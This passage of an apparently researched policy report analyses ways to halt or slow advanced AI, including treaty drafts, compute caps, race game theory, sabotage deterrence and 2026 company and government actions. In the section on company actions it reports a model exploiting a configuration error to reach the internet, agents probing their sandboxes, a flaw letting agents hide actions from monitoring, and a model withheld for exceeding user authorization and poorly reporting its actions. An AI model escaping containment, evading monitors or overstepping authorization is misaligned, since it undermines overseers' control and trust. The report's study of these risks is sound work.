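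Penalties for countries start with trade sanctions, frozen assets and visa bans. As a last resort, a member state may sabotage, seize or bomb an AI project, even in a country that has not joined, and the other members promise not to treat this as aggression. A state may withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it must give up its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and it can still be attacked if it resumes dangerous work. These terms answer Yudkowsky's question to Critch about what happens to countries that refuse.

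The threat is least credible against the United States and China themselves, which have large militaries and nuclear weapons. If either expelled the inspectors, it would still have its chips and could start training at once. Scher and colleagues considered having governments destroy existing chips and dismantle the supply chain, after which a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because people would lose the benefits of existing AI. They also mention switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

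Like many arms treaties, the draft has no end date, but such treaties do sometimes end. The United States and the Soviet Union signed one on intermediate-range missiles in 1987, and the United States left it in 2019, citing Russian violations. If an AI ban had a 3% chance of collapsing each year, the chance that it would still hold would be about 40% after 30 years (0.97³⁰) and about 5% after a century. A permanent ban would need a far lower yearly chance of collapse, and one of Barten's critics doubted that any state in history has been stable enough to achieve that.

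### Rules that stop development only when auditors find danger

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would let developers continue until their work looks too dangerous. Projects above a compute threshold would need rigorous oversight. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and risk management. An international network of AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk were unacceptable.

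The compute threshold therefore does much less than MIRI's cap, because auditors use it only to decide where to look. It still has to be low enough to catch every dangerous project. In the proposals for international agreements reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues, thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of 10,000. The lowest figure comes from *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), which drafts a worldwide moratorium whose members would review the threshold at least once a year. Nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, so each group had to choose its own margin for error.

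A pause under the conditional treaty depends on auditors recognizing danger, and Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that auditors can do this only poorly. Slightly rewording a test question can change a model's score considerably, and no one can list every way an AI might cause harm. The British institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

Test results are also hard to interpret. Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues discuss, points out that a model that cannot answer biology questions probably can't help someone make a biological weapon, but a model that can answer them may not be able to help either. He suggests tests that would settle the question, such as a controlled trial of whether AI lets non-experts make such a weapon. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to prove that their systems are safe. They concede that the most convincing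 proof would explain how a system reaches its conclusions, which developers cannot yet do.

MIRI's draft forbids many harmless models because its rules cannot separate them from dangerous ones, while the conditional treaty may let a dangerous model through. The conditional treaty may also stop a dangerous model too late. If auditors discover the danger by testing a trained model, the model already exists, and someone could steal it. In Barten and Martin's scenario of an AI attacking from inside the laboratory, the AI might act before the audit is finished. However, the conditional treaty requires developers to give up less, and its auditors can let a project continue as well as stop it, whereas MIRI's halt has no developed procedure for letting projects continue.

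### Why a compute cap weakens

A cap on training compute limits what people can build only as long as they need that much compute to build it. Researchers keep finding better designs, training methods and data, so the amount of compute required for any given ability keeps falling. Let M be the safety margin, meaning the compute that a dangerous system would need with today's methods divided by the cap. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, the cap stops protecting anyone after

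T = ln M / ln g years.

Estimates of g vary widely. Anson Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, a factor of nearly 3 a year. In December 2025, the research organization Epoch AI put the factor at about 6, with wide uncertainty. That month, a MIRI researcher estimated a factor of 16 to 60 for catch-up progress, the fall in the compute developers need to match an ability that someone else has already reached.

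Suppose a dangerous system would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train with today's methods. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP then leaves a thousandfold margin. The largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, 16 H100s, would currently need two years to match today's best 10²⁴-FLOP model. The last column shows how long it would need after one year of progress.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | A thousandfold margin lasts | Time on 16 H100s, one year from now |
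|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.3 years | About 8 months |
| 6 times | 3.9 years | About 4 months |
| 16 times | 2.5 years | About 6 weeks |
| 60 times | 1.7 years | About 12 days |

The thousandfold margin is an assumption, but raising it to a million would only double these times. Even a single estimate can give a wide range. Ho and colleagues put the halving time at 5 to 14 months, so the thousandfold margin could last from about 4 to about 12 years.

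The highest estimate of the rate is probably not the right one for a ban. Developers who are catching up can train on the output of stronger models, copy published methods and hire people who know what worked. If a halt keeps everyone from building a dangerous system, nobody can learn from one in these ways. But the high estimates do apply to abilities that already exist, which would spread to smaller and smaller computers under a ban.

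A single discovery might sharply reduce the compute AI requires without giving regulators the some warning that steady progress does. According to Scher and colleagues, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about 7, or roughly two years of normal progress at once. A completely different approach to AI might need so little compute that a cap would not affect it.

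### What could slow the erosion, and what it would cost

These rates all come from years when AI companies were free to experiment and had more compute every year. A serious ban would change that. Many ideas that help small models do nothing for large ones, so if the ban stopped large experiments, researchers would lose much of their evidence about which ideas work. The ban would also end most of the funding and keep law-abiding researchers from publishing.

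The longer the halt has to last, the more research limits must slow progress. If they cut yearly progress from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5, a thousandfold margin would last 17 years instead of 6.3. For the margin to last 30 years, progress could be no faster than about 26% a year. Scher and colleagues want a halt that can last for decades if necessary, so their plan relies as much on an unprecedented slowdown in research as on controlling chips.

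Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but wrote for himself, doubts that governments could verify such a slowdown. In an essay on "capability restraint", his term for slowing, steering or stopping AI development for safety, he argues that a government can enforce research limits fairly well at home but would struggle to check that a rival is following them. American spies might notice a new Chinese data center, but they could hardly be sure that no secret team was working on better algorithms. The Soviet Union, for example, ran a huge biological weapons program for years after signing a treaty against them.

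Each government may then continue research in secret because it expects the other to, even if both would rather stop. At the rate Ho and colleagues found, Carlsmith calculates that a secret project with a tenth of a leading developer's compute could catch up in a little over two years if the leader made no further progress. With a hundredth of the compute, it would take about four and a half years. He acknowledges that progress might slow during a pause, but also that AI systems able to do AI research could speed it up.

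Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing anyone from obtaining world-ending AI for at least a few years, and possibly much longer, but that a pause of decades may be impossible because research is hard to control. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful because they expect governments that fully understood the danger to make a much greater effort. They disagree mainly about how well one state can detect a small research project in another, and there is no direct evidence about this for AI.

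Regulators could also keep lowering the cap. The MIRI draft lets its technical body test models trained under the limits, watch for progress that the research ban failed to prevent, and adjust the thresholds. In an emergency, the head of that body can change the thresholds immediately for 30 days, after which the change needs the agreement of both the United States and China.

Lowering the cap restores the safety margin, but it brings the ban closer to ordinary computing. If regulators divided the cap by 3 every year, it would reach about 10²² FLOP after four years. A small company could once have done that much training in a week on 16 chips without telling anyone, but it would now be at the worldwide limit. The largest cluster allowed without monitoring would also have to shrink, from 16 H100s to about 5 after one year, 2 after two years and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues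 expect that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if progress continued. They doubt that governments could monitor people's computers, and think it would be wrong to do so. They therefore present limits on research as the less harmful option.

### How a halt would end

A halt needs some condition for ending it, unless people intend never to build advanced AI. Scher and colleagues suggest several, including a research field with a record of solving alignment problems over many years, an established consensus that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and an internationally monitored project to build the first systems. None of these comes with a test for whether it has been met. Because the United States and China must both agree to relax the rules, either could prolong the halt after the other was convinced it was safe to proceed. Requiring both to agree protects the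 ban from short-term pressure, but it could also lead a country to withdraw if the two disagree about safety.

Carlsmith warns against demanding proof of safety, because during the wait people keep dying of causes that a safe superintelligence might cure, and humanity remains exposed to other dangers such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. He puts an individual's yearly risk of death at about 0.75% and the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1%. On these figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 percentage points, for someone who cares mainly about humanity's whole future, or by closer to 1 point, for someone who cares mainly about people alive today.

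For example, suppose that building superintelligence now carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that safety research halves this risk every five years. If the only downside of waiting is a 0.1% yearly risk to humanity, it is best to wait about 24 years, when the risk of catastrophe has fallen to 0.7%. If we also count each person's own risk of dying, which brings the yearly risk of waiting to 0.85%, it is best to wait about nine years, when the risk of catastrophe is still near 6%. These starting figures are invented, but they illustrate that the right length for a halt depends on how fast safety research progresses, and that a halt during which nobody learns anything is not worth the risk of waiting.

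Carlsmith would therefore prefer a series of checkpoints to one long pause. At each level of ability, a developer would have to meet a safety standard before going on to the next. Within one country, this could work much like aircraft regulation, where a company submits evidence to a neutral regulator that keeps it confidential. It is much harder between rival countries. To show that a halt could safely end, the United States might have to tell an international body how its next system works. It would assume that the details would reach Beijing, where a secret project could use them to break the halt.

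The halt also has to last long enough for the work planned for it. Yudkowsky and Soares want researchers to spend the time enhancing human intelligence, so that smarter people can solve alignment. Carlsmith expects that enhancing biological brains would take more than a decade, counting the research, the enhancement itself and the enhanced people's work on alignment. He thinks a ban is unlikely to last that long.

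Another objection is that AI abilities could jump suddenly when a halt ends. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of 3 each year during a five-year halt, while the world's stock of AI chips doubled each year. The cap would keep developers from combining these gains. As soon as it ended, they could train models with the equivalent of 3⁵ × 2⁵, or nearly 8,000, times as much compute as before. Without the halt, the same increase would have been spread over five years, and everyone else would have had some time to adapt to each new system.

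This objection is strongest against a cap that doesn't restrict research or chip production. The MIRI draft restricts research on both algorithms and chips, and allows its council to limit how many chips companies make each year, so fewer chips and algorithmic advances would accumulate. Regulators could also raise the cap in small steps, but only if the halt ends as planned. If it collapses because a major power leaves, several countries may suddenly use everything they have accumulated, and each will have a reason to hurry.

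### What weaker rules can still do

Rules that fall short of a global ban would delay dangerous AI for less time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. Such delays leave the long-term danger unchanged unless people use them to reduce it. Carlsmith thinks the first few years of a pause would be the most valuable for safety research, because researchers would start with the easiest improvements.

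A domestic law can also require every company in a country to show that its system is safe before training or releasing it. Companies that want to be more careful could then do so without falling behind their domestic competitors. The law would not restrict developers abroad, and the country might lose some of its lead.

Other measures make a later ban possible. Before anyone agrees to a halt, governments could start tracking chips, set up hotlines between Washington and Beijing, and test ways of verifying what a data center is doing. Scher and colleagues expect that chips able to report securely on their own use need two to five years of development, and that fitting the technology to existing chips would take another one or two. If governments began this work only after agreeing on a ban, they would have to rely on inspectors at every site for the first several years, while the cap was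 losing its effect.

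## Whether companies and states would hold back

A ban lasts only while the governments and companies that could build superintelligence prefer the ban to a race. People who favor racing usually argue that they have no choice, because if they don't build superintelligence, someone worse will. As *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* explains, this argument has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation. In such a game, nobody holds back unless something enforces an agreement, and there is no authority above the United States and China to enforce one.

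### A race in numbers

Carlsmith thinks this picture may make the situation look harder than it is. He imagines two rival countries. One country expects that if it builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction and a 50% chance of a world order that it leads. If its rival builds superintelligence first, it puts the chance of extinction at 60%. If neither rushes, the eventual risk of extinction falls to 10%, and the resulting world order is somewhere between one it leads and one its rival leads.

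Carlsmith doesn't put values on these orders, so the ones used here are illustrative. Extinction is worth 0 to the country, an order it leads 100, an order the rival leads 40 and a shared order 70. Holding back together is worth 0.9 × 70 = 63, and rushing alone is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50. If only the rival rushes, the country gets 0.4 × 40 = 16. If both rush, each has an even chance of being first, so the country gets the average of 50 and 16, which is 33.

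| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 63 | 16 |
| **Country rushes** | 50 | 33 |

The country's best move is to copy the rival, and the same is true for the rival if it sees the same numbers from its own side. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, though any of them could catch a hare alone. Mutual restraint and a race are both stable, since neither side gains by changing its move alone.

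The outcome therefore depends on what each side expects the other to do. By holding back, the country gains 13 points if the rival also holds back and loses 17 if the rival rushes, so it should hold back only if it thinks the chance that the rival will too is above 17/30, or about 57%. Carlsmith warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because a government that announces that its rival will obviously cheat gives the rival a reason to cheat.

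Hostility can turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the country values an order led by its rival at v, and a shared order at the midpoint between v and 100. Holding back together is then worth 0.9 × (100 + v)/2, or 45 + 0.45v, while rushing alone is still worth 50. If v is below about 11, rushing is the best move whatever the rival does. A government that considers life under its rival almost as bad as extinction will race, even though it would rather both held back than both raced.

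The game also depends on how dangerous each side thinks its own project is. With the original values, a country would prefer rushing alone to mutual restraint if it put its own risk of causing extinction below 37%. Even if restraint removed the danger completely, the shared order would be worth only 70, so a country that saw less than a 30% risk in rushing alone would still prefer to rush. Many people who take the danger seriously put the risk lower than that, and for them Carlsmith's example isn't a stag hunt unless they also care less about who leads.

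Carlsmith points out that if both countries rush, each may add its own risk of extinction. This would strengthen the case for restraint. Suppose the loser of the race finishes its system too, and the two projects fail independently. Humanity then survives 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the time, and racing is worth 0.2 × 70 = 14. A country gets 16 by holding back alone, so restraint is the best move whatever the rival does.

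Researchers have not settled which game fits. Abraham, Kavner and Moon use the pessimistic one in the title of their report for the research organization RAND, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue for a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. They start from two assumptions that might lead the United States to race: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. They argue that under these assumptions a race would raise the risks of war between great powers, losing control of the AI and undermining liberal democracy. This is a strong argument against racing for military reasons, but it does not address a government that sees AI mainly as a source of economic growth.

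### What makes restraint easier, and how false beliefs prevent it

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate. One is trust. The other four correspond to the numbers in the table: a large shared gain if everyone cooperates, a small loss for a developer who cooperates alone, a small advantage for a developer who defects alone, and a large shared loss if everyone defects.

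Diplomats can work on each of these. If inspectors caught a cheating rival early enough for the country to respond, holding back alone might be worth 25 instead of 16, and the trust required would fall from 57% to 38%. Binding promises to share the benefits of AI would also help. If they raised the value of living under the rival's order from 40 to 60, and that of the shared order from 70 to 80, the trust required would be only 37%.

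All this assumes that the players understand the game. Carlsmith stresses that they may not, and that one player with false beliefs can make things worse than a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a government believes that it has a 60% chance of winning the race and that AI carries no risk of extinction. It would value a race at 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 = 76 and a shared order at only 70, so it would refuse a treaty even if it were certain that everyone would obey. A rival that fully understood the danger would then also rush, because rushing would be worth 33 to it and holding back only 16.

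False beliefs about whose project is safer matter less. In Carlsmith's example, each country may believe that its own project is the safer one, and they can't both be right. But if both accept that either project carries a 50% risk, the value of holding back alone rises only to 20 and the value of a race only to 35, and the game remains a stag hunt. Restraint depends much more on both governments believing in the danger than on their agreeing about whose engineers are more careful.

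### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes how states might restrain each other without a treaty. A state that saw a rival getting close to dominance through AI could sabotage the rival's project. It might begin with spying and hidden cyberattacks on training runs, and go as far as bombing data centers. If every state expected such sabotage, none would try to dominate. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

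In the model, the threat of sabotage is fairly credible. A country whose rival has started to rush gets 33 points if it joins the race. If it tries sabotage instead, it gets 63 points if the sabotage succeeds and restores mutual restraint, or 16 if the sabotage fails and the country is left behind. Sabotage is the better choice if it works more than about 36% of the time. If the risk of starting a war lowers the value of sabotage by 10 points, it has to work more than about 57% of the time.

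The threat of sabotage deters a government from rushing only if being sabotaged would leave it worse off than mutual restraint. Suppose a government places no value on its rival's order, so that rushing alone is worth 50 to it and mutual restraint 45. If sabotage returns it to mutual restraint, it loses nothing by trying and will try again. If sabotage leaves it 5 points below mutual restraint, sabotage has to succeed more than half the time to deter it. If sabotage leaves it 20 points below, sabotage has to succeed more than one time in five.

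Carlsmith thinks one serious advantage of this kind of deterrence is that it could arise from existing rivalries without anyone having to design or agree to it. But he considers it dangerously unstable, partly because it depends on states being unable to defend their projects. A state could bury its data centers, spread them out or keep copies of its models elsewhere. Each side also has to notice when the other is close to success, which is hard if the decisive progress is in software. A government that is unsure may strike too late, or bomb a harmless project and start a war.

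Sabotage also cannot stop a project small enough to hide. The threat of sabotage is probably more useful as support for a treaty, as in MIRI's draft. Carlsmith suggests the parties could build their approved data centers in places that are easy to attack, so that each could stop the other if the agreement broke down.

### What companies did in 2026

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a company can also hold back on its own. A company that is ahead can "burn" its lead, spending the extra time on safety without falling behind, but this gives it only as much time as the lead lasts. A company can also drop out of the race and accept falling behind, perhaps to set an example or because it refuses to risk being the one that destroys humanity, even if someone else will take that risk. Dropping out leaves the danger from everyone else in place.

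In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A company that promises to stop regardless of what its rivals do accepts a payoff of 16 when it could have 33, so the model predicts that companies will drop such pledges once they expect their rivals to continue. Anthropic's decision fits that prediction, but ordinary commercial pressure would explain it equally well.

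On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that AI progress should slow enough for safety work to keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. A few days later, an OpenAI executive revealed that the company had already been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks, according to *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026). Statements like these could move a stag hunt toward restraint, since each company learns that its main rivals say they want to slow down too.

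The companies then took more modest steps. In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws the agents found and resumed training on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

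OpenAI also gave up a release. In late September, Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorized, or at telling them what it had done. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, days before Anthropic's shares began trading, and advertised that the new model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

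On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security. He called this "very substantial". Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) reports that more than 100 employees were moving to safety work. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) adds that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, and that Amodei denied that any incident had prompted the delay.

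OpenAI's two decisions are weak evidence that companies will hold back for the common good. A company whose models escape their test environment or exceed their users' instructions has good reasons to stop and repair them even if it cares only about winning. Anthropic's delay is better evidence, because the company had less to gain from it and a competitor had just released a stronger product. But the delay lasts weeks, while Carlsmith's case is for years of restraint, and no leading company has yet given up its competitive position.

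Employees may want more restraint than their employers have offered. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios column, cites reports that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their strongest internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones entirely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, doubts that a company can lead the AI race and improve it at the same time. Anthropic's "race to the top" strategy is to set an example of responsible practice that market forces push others to copy. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic also races toward superintelligence to gain this influence, which leads others to race as well, and that the practices it spreads are still far from adequate.

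Amodei's optimism about safety makes his position consistent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on the choices of the people who build and govern it, and is not fixed in advance. Someone who thinks a careful developer can make the risk small will prefer a regulated race to a halt, as the 37% threshold in the model suggests. Amodei calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, citing AI's benefits, his belief that it can be built safely, and the danger that authoritarian states will build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

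### What the companies asked governments to do

By late November the leading companies were asking for rules that would bind all of them. Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments, safety tests, and independent auditors with the same access as employees. He also proposed safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further, and a 60-to-90-day wait before they may use a new model to develop the next one. Ya Libnan reports that he would let the government stop a training run or hold back a model, and that he argued only a law could make every company comply.

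The waiting period would slow AI development but not stop it. If each generation of models took six months to build and the wait added two or three months, progress would slow by a quarter to a third. Companies could reduce the effect by doing other work while they waited, such as building data centers or running experiments with older models.

On the same day, Ya Libnan reports, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with laboratories proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. They warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. These requests fit the stag hunt well because companies that would lose by slowing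 down alone are asking someone to make the others slow down too. The companies also risk little by making these requests while Congress is unlikely to act on them.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that some AI safety experts thought Amodei's plan would not prevent the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a stricter bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Their bill is the American proposal closest to Barten's lasting regulation, although a national ban would not stop projects abroad.

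### What governments had put in force

The companies' main agreement with the American government is a voluntary White House accord, signed at the end of September, in which leading AI companies promised to police themselves. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the timetable that officials and companies set on December 3. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and aimed to have an independent board committee at each company review compliance by the same date.

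Such auditors could discover a dangerous model, but the timetable gives nobody the power to stop its training or release. It also leaves out Microsoft and every foreign developer. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Ya Libnan reported "no new laws, no real enforcement" in the United States.

The European Union has stronger powers over releases. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission ask a company to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw the model from the European market. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue, or €15 million if that is more.

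These powers come too late for some of the dangers this report has described. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research and development before putting them on the market, so the Commission has no clear power to halt a training run and could not stop an AI that attacked from inside the laboratory. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, and a company that stays out of the European market can ignore it.

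New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, and the state can fine those that don't. They do not need the state's permission to train or release a model. The main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a small company that found a much cheaper way to build dangerous AI could escape them.

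None of these measures could replace a pivotal act, since none can stop someone from building a dangerous system. Reporting and auditing could still make stricter rules possible. A government has to know who is carrying out training runs before it can license them, and its companies have to be audited before it can assure a rival state that they are holding back.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

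The United States and China took a first step in late September 2026, when their presidents agreed on a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The channel is meant to let each government warn the other about dangerous incidents. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected it to cover incidents such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, noted that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on.

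The channel could prevent a war that starts with a misunderstanding. After an AI-driven attack, the government whose company lost control of the AI could explain what had happened. This also makes deterrence by sabotage somewhat less dangerous. But a hotline does not limit either country's AI development. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allowed. He pointed out that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Each therefore has some hope of winning, which makes rushing more attractive than it would be if the race were already lost.

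The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Either country could follow this rule while building superintelligence as fast as possible. Both sides also promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

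Their public positions remain far apart. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate so that AI always stays under human control. At the same gathering, Trump described AI as almost entirely positive and rejected any "globalist" regulation of it, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports. If Trump means what he says, the United States currently resembles the government in the model that would refuse even a treaty that everyone obeyed. Xi sounds more open to an agreement, but he risks nothing by saying so while the United States refuses, and a country that is behind gains more from a mutual slowdown than the country in the lead.

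Some Americans would rather negotiate from a stronger position. Carlsmith describes Amodei's 2024 plan, in which a coalition of democracies builds a clear lead, keeps chips from its adversaries, and then offers other countries a share of the benefits if they support its strategy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, likewise proposed offering China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. A generous offer could make the race less desperate for the loser. But the coalition has to race to gain its lead, and while racing it takes the risk that the later agreement is supposed to prevent.

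Carlsmith thinks people dismiss international restraint too quickly, because the political climate may change as AI visibly transforms the world. He repeats Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilized 60 to 80 million people against a danger they believed in. However, the Allies could see their enemy's armies, while the worst danger from AI may stay invisible until it is too late to act.

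### Do domestic rules slow the wrong people?

Critics of domestic regulation argue that it slows the most careful developers and lets others take the lead. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, made a version of this argument when he called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that benefit the companies that asked for them. He argued that a large laboratory with a single family of models can afford audits and risk assessments, but the many small companies that customize their own models cannot.

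Congress could meet much of this objection by applying the costly rules only above a threshold of compute or revenue. But Ya Libnan notes that AI safety advocates have long warned about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Exempting small developers would leave out some of the people who may become dangerous as the necessary compute falls, while including them would do some of the harm Sacks describes.

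The international version of the objection is harder to answer, because the countries that pass and enforce such laws may be the ones with the most cautious developers. If American companies made no other progress while they waited, two 90-day waits or three 60-day waits would use up the six-month lead over China that Scher and colleagues estimated. Carlsmith accepts that democracies could lose ground to authoritarian states in this way, and criticizes AI safety advocates for being reluctant to admit it.

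Amodei proposes slowing China as well. The National quotes him as wanting to combine domestic rules with strong controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. He would also block Chinese companies from using foreign data centers remotely, protect American models from theft, and crack down on distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. If these measures lengthened the American lead from six months to a year, American companies could delay twice as long without falling behind.

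Export controls also make an agreement harder to reach. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington stepped up its efforts to restrict China's access to AI technology, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Such controls reduce what the United States would lose by holding back first, but they also reduce China's trust that the United States wants a shared outcome and encourage it to build its own chip industry. China will need the controlled technology less each year, so the controls are most useful to a government that plans to use its lead to work on safety soon.

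## How fast AI advances and how much time that leaves

A six-month lead matters little if AI improves slowly but could be decisive if it improves fast enough. Whether a two-year legislative process finishes in time also depends on how far AI advances in those two years. A pivotal act suits a world in which one project suddenly pulls ahead of all the others, while regulation and gradual defenses suit one in which change takes years.

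### Slow and fast takeoff

According to the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. These categories don't specify when a takeoff begins or ends. In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested a test that anyone could check against economic statistics, in which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff by this test would change the world economy faster than anything before it.

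One difficulty with Christiano's test is that AI can advance steadily for years while it is still too small a part of the economy to show up in world output. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows this by dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. For example, if everything else grows by 3% a year and the AI part triples every year, output grows by a factor of 2.2 in the four years before its first one-year doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. If the AI part quadruples every year instead, output grows by a factor of only 1.7 in those four years, and the takeoff counts as fast. The AI part grows at a constant rate in both cases.

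Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, avoids this problem by measuring what AI could do, whether or not businesses have adopted it. He defines takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. According to *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a review of the report, he forecast that this would take about three years and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. The review compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down.

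Davidson's forecast relies on "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing with the quality of the algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that training compute has grown four to five times a year since 2010, and that better algorithms multiply effective compute by about another three each year. Together these multiply it by at least 12 a year. At that rate, takeoff would last about 2.8 years if AI able to do every task needed 1,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do 20% of them, which is only an assumption. At twice the pace, it would last 1.4 years. If regulators froze training compute and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, it would last 6.3 years.

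### Date, speed and lead

The date when powerful AI arrives, the speed at which it then improves (the takeoff speed), and the first project's lead over its rivals are separate things, though people often confuse them. A ban can delay powerful AI but make takeoff faster if chips and algorithms accumulate during the ban. Whether someone expects powerful AI in 2028 or 2050, they may expect either a slow or a fast takeoff.

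How much power a lead of a few months gives a project depends on how fast AI is advancing. If effective compute grows by a factor of 12 a year, a project six months ahead has about 3.5 times as much as its rival. If AI-driven research made progress ten times faster, the same six months would give it about 250,000 times as much. The rival might go through the same acceleration half a year later, but by then the leader could have acted. For this reason, Ord (2026) warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that self-improving AI makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Yudkowsky's plan needs something like the faster case, because a factor of 3.5 probably would not let one team overrule every government in the world.

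Martin's combined strategy requires AI that is useful for defense to arrive well before AI that can take over, so that people have time to build and install what it designs. A slow takeoff makes this possible but isn't enough. A commenter under *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* expected AI to stay clever enough to kill everyone but not clever enough to save them for a long time, perhaps forever. If so, a slower takeoff only prolongs the dangerous period, and protection has to come from restraint.

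### How AI could speed up its own development

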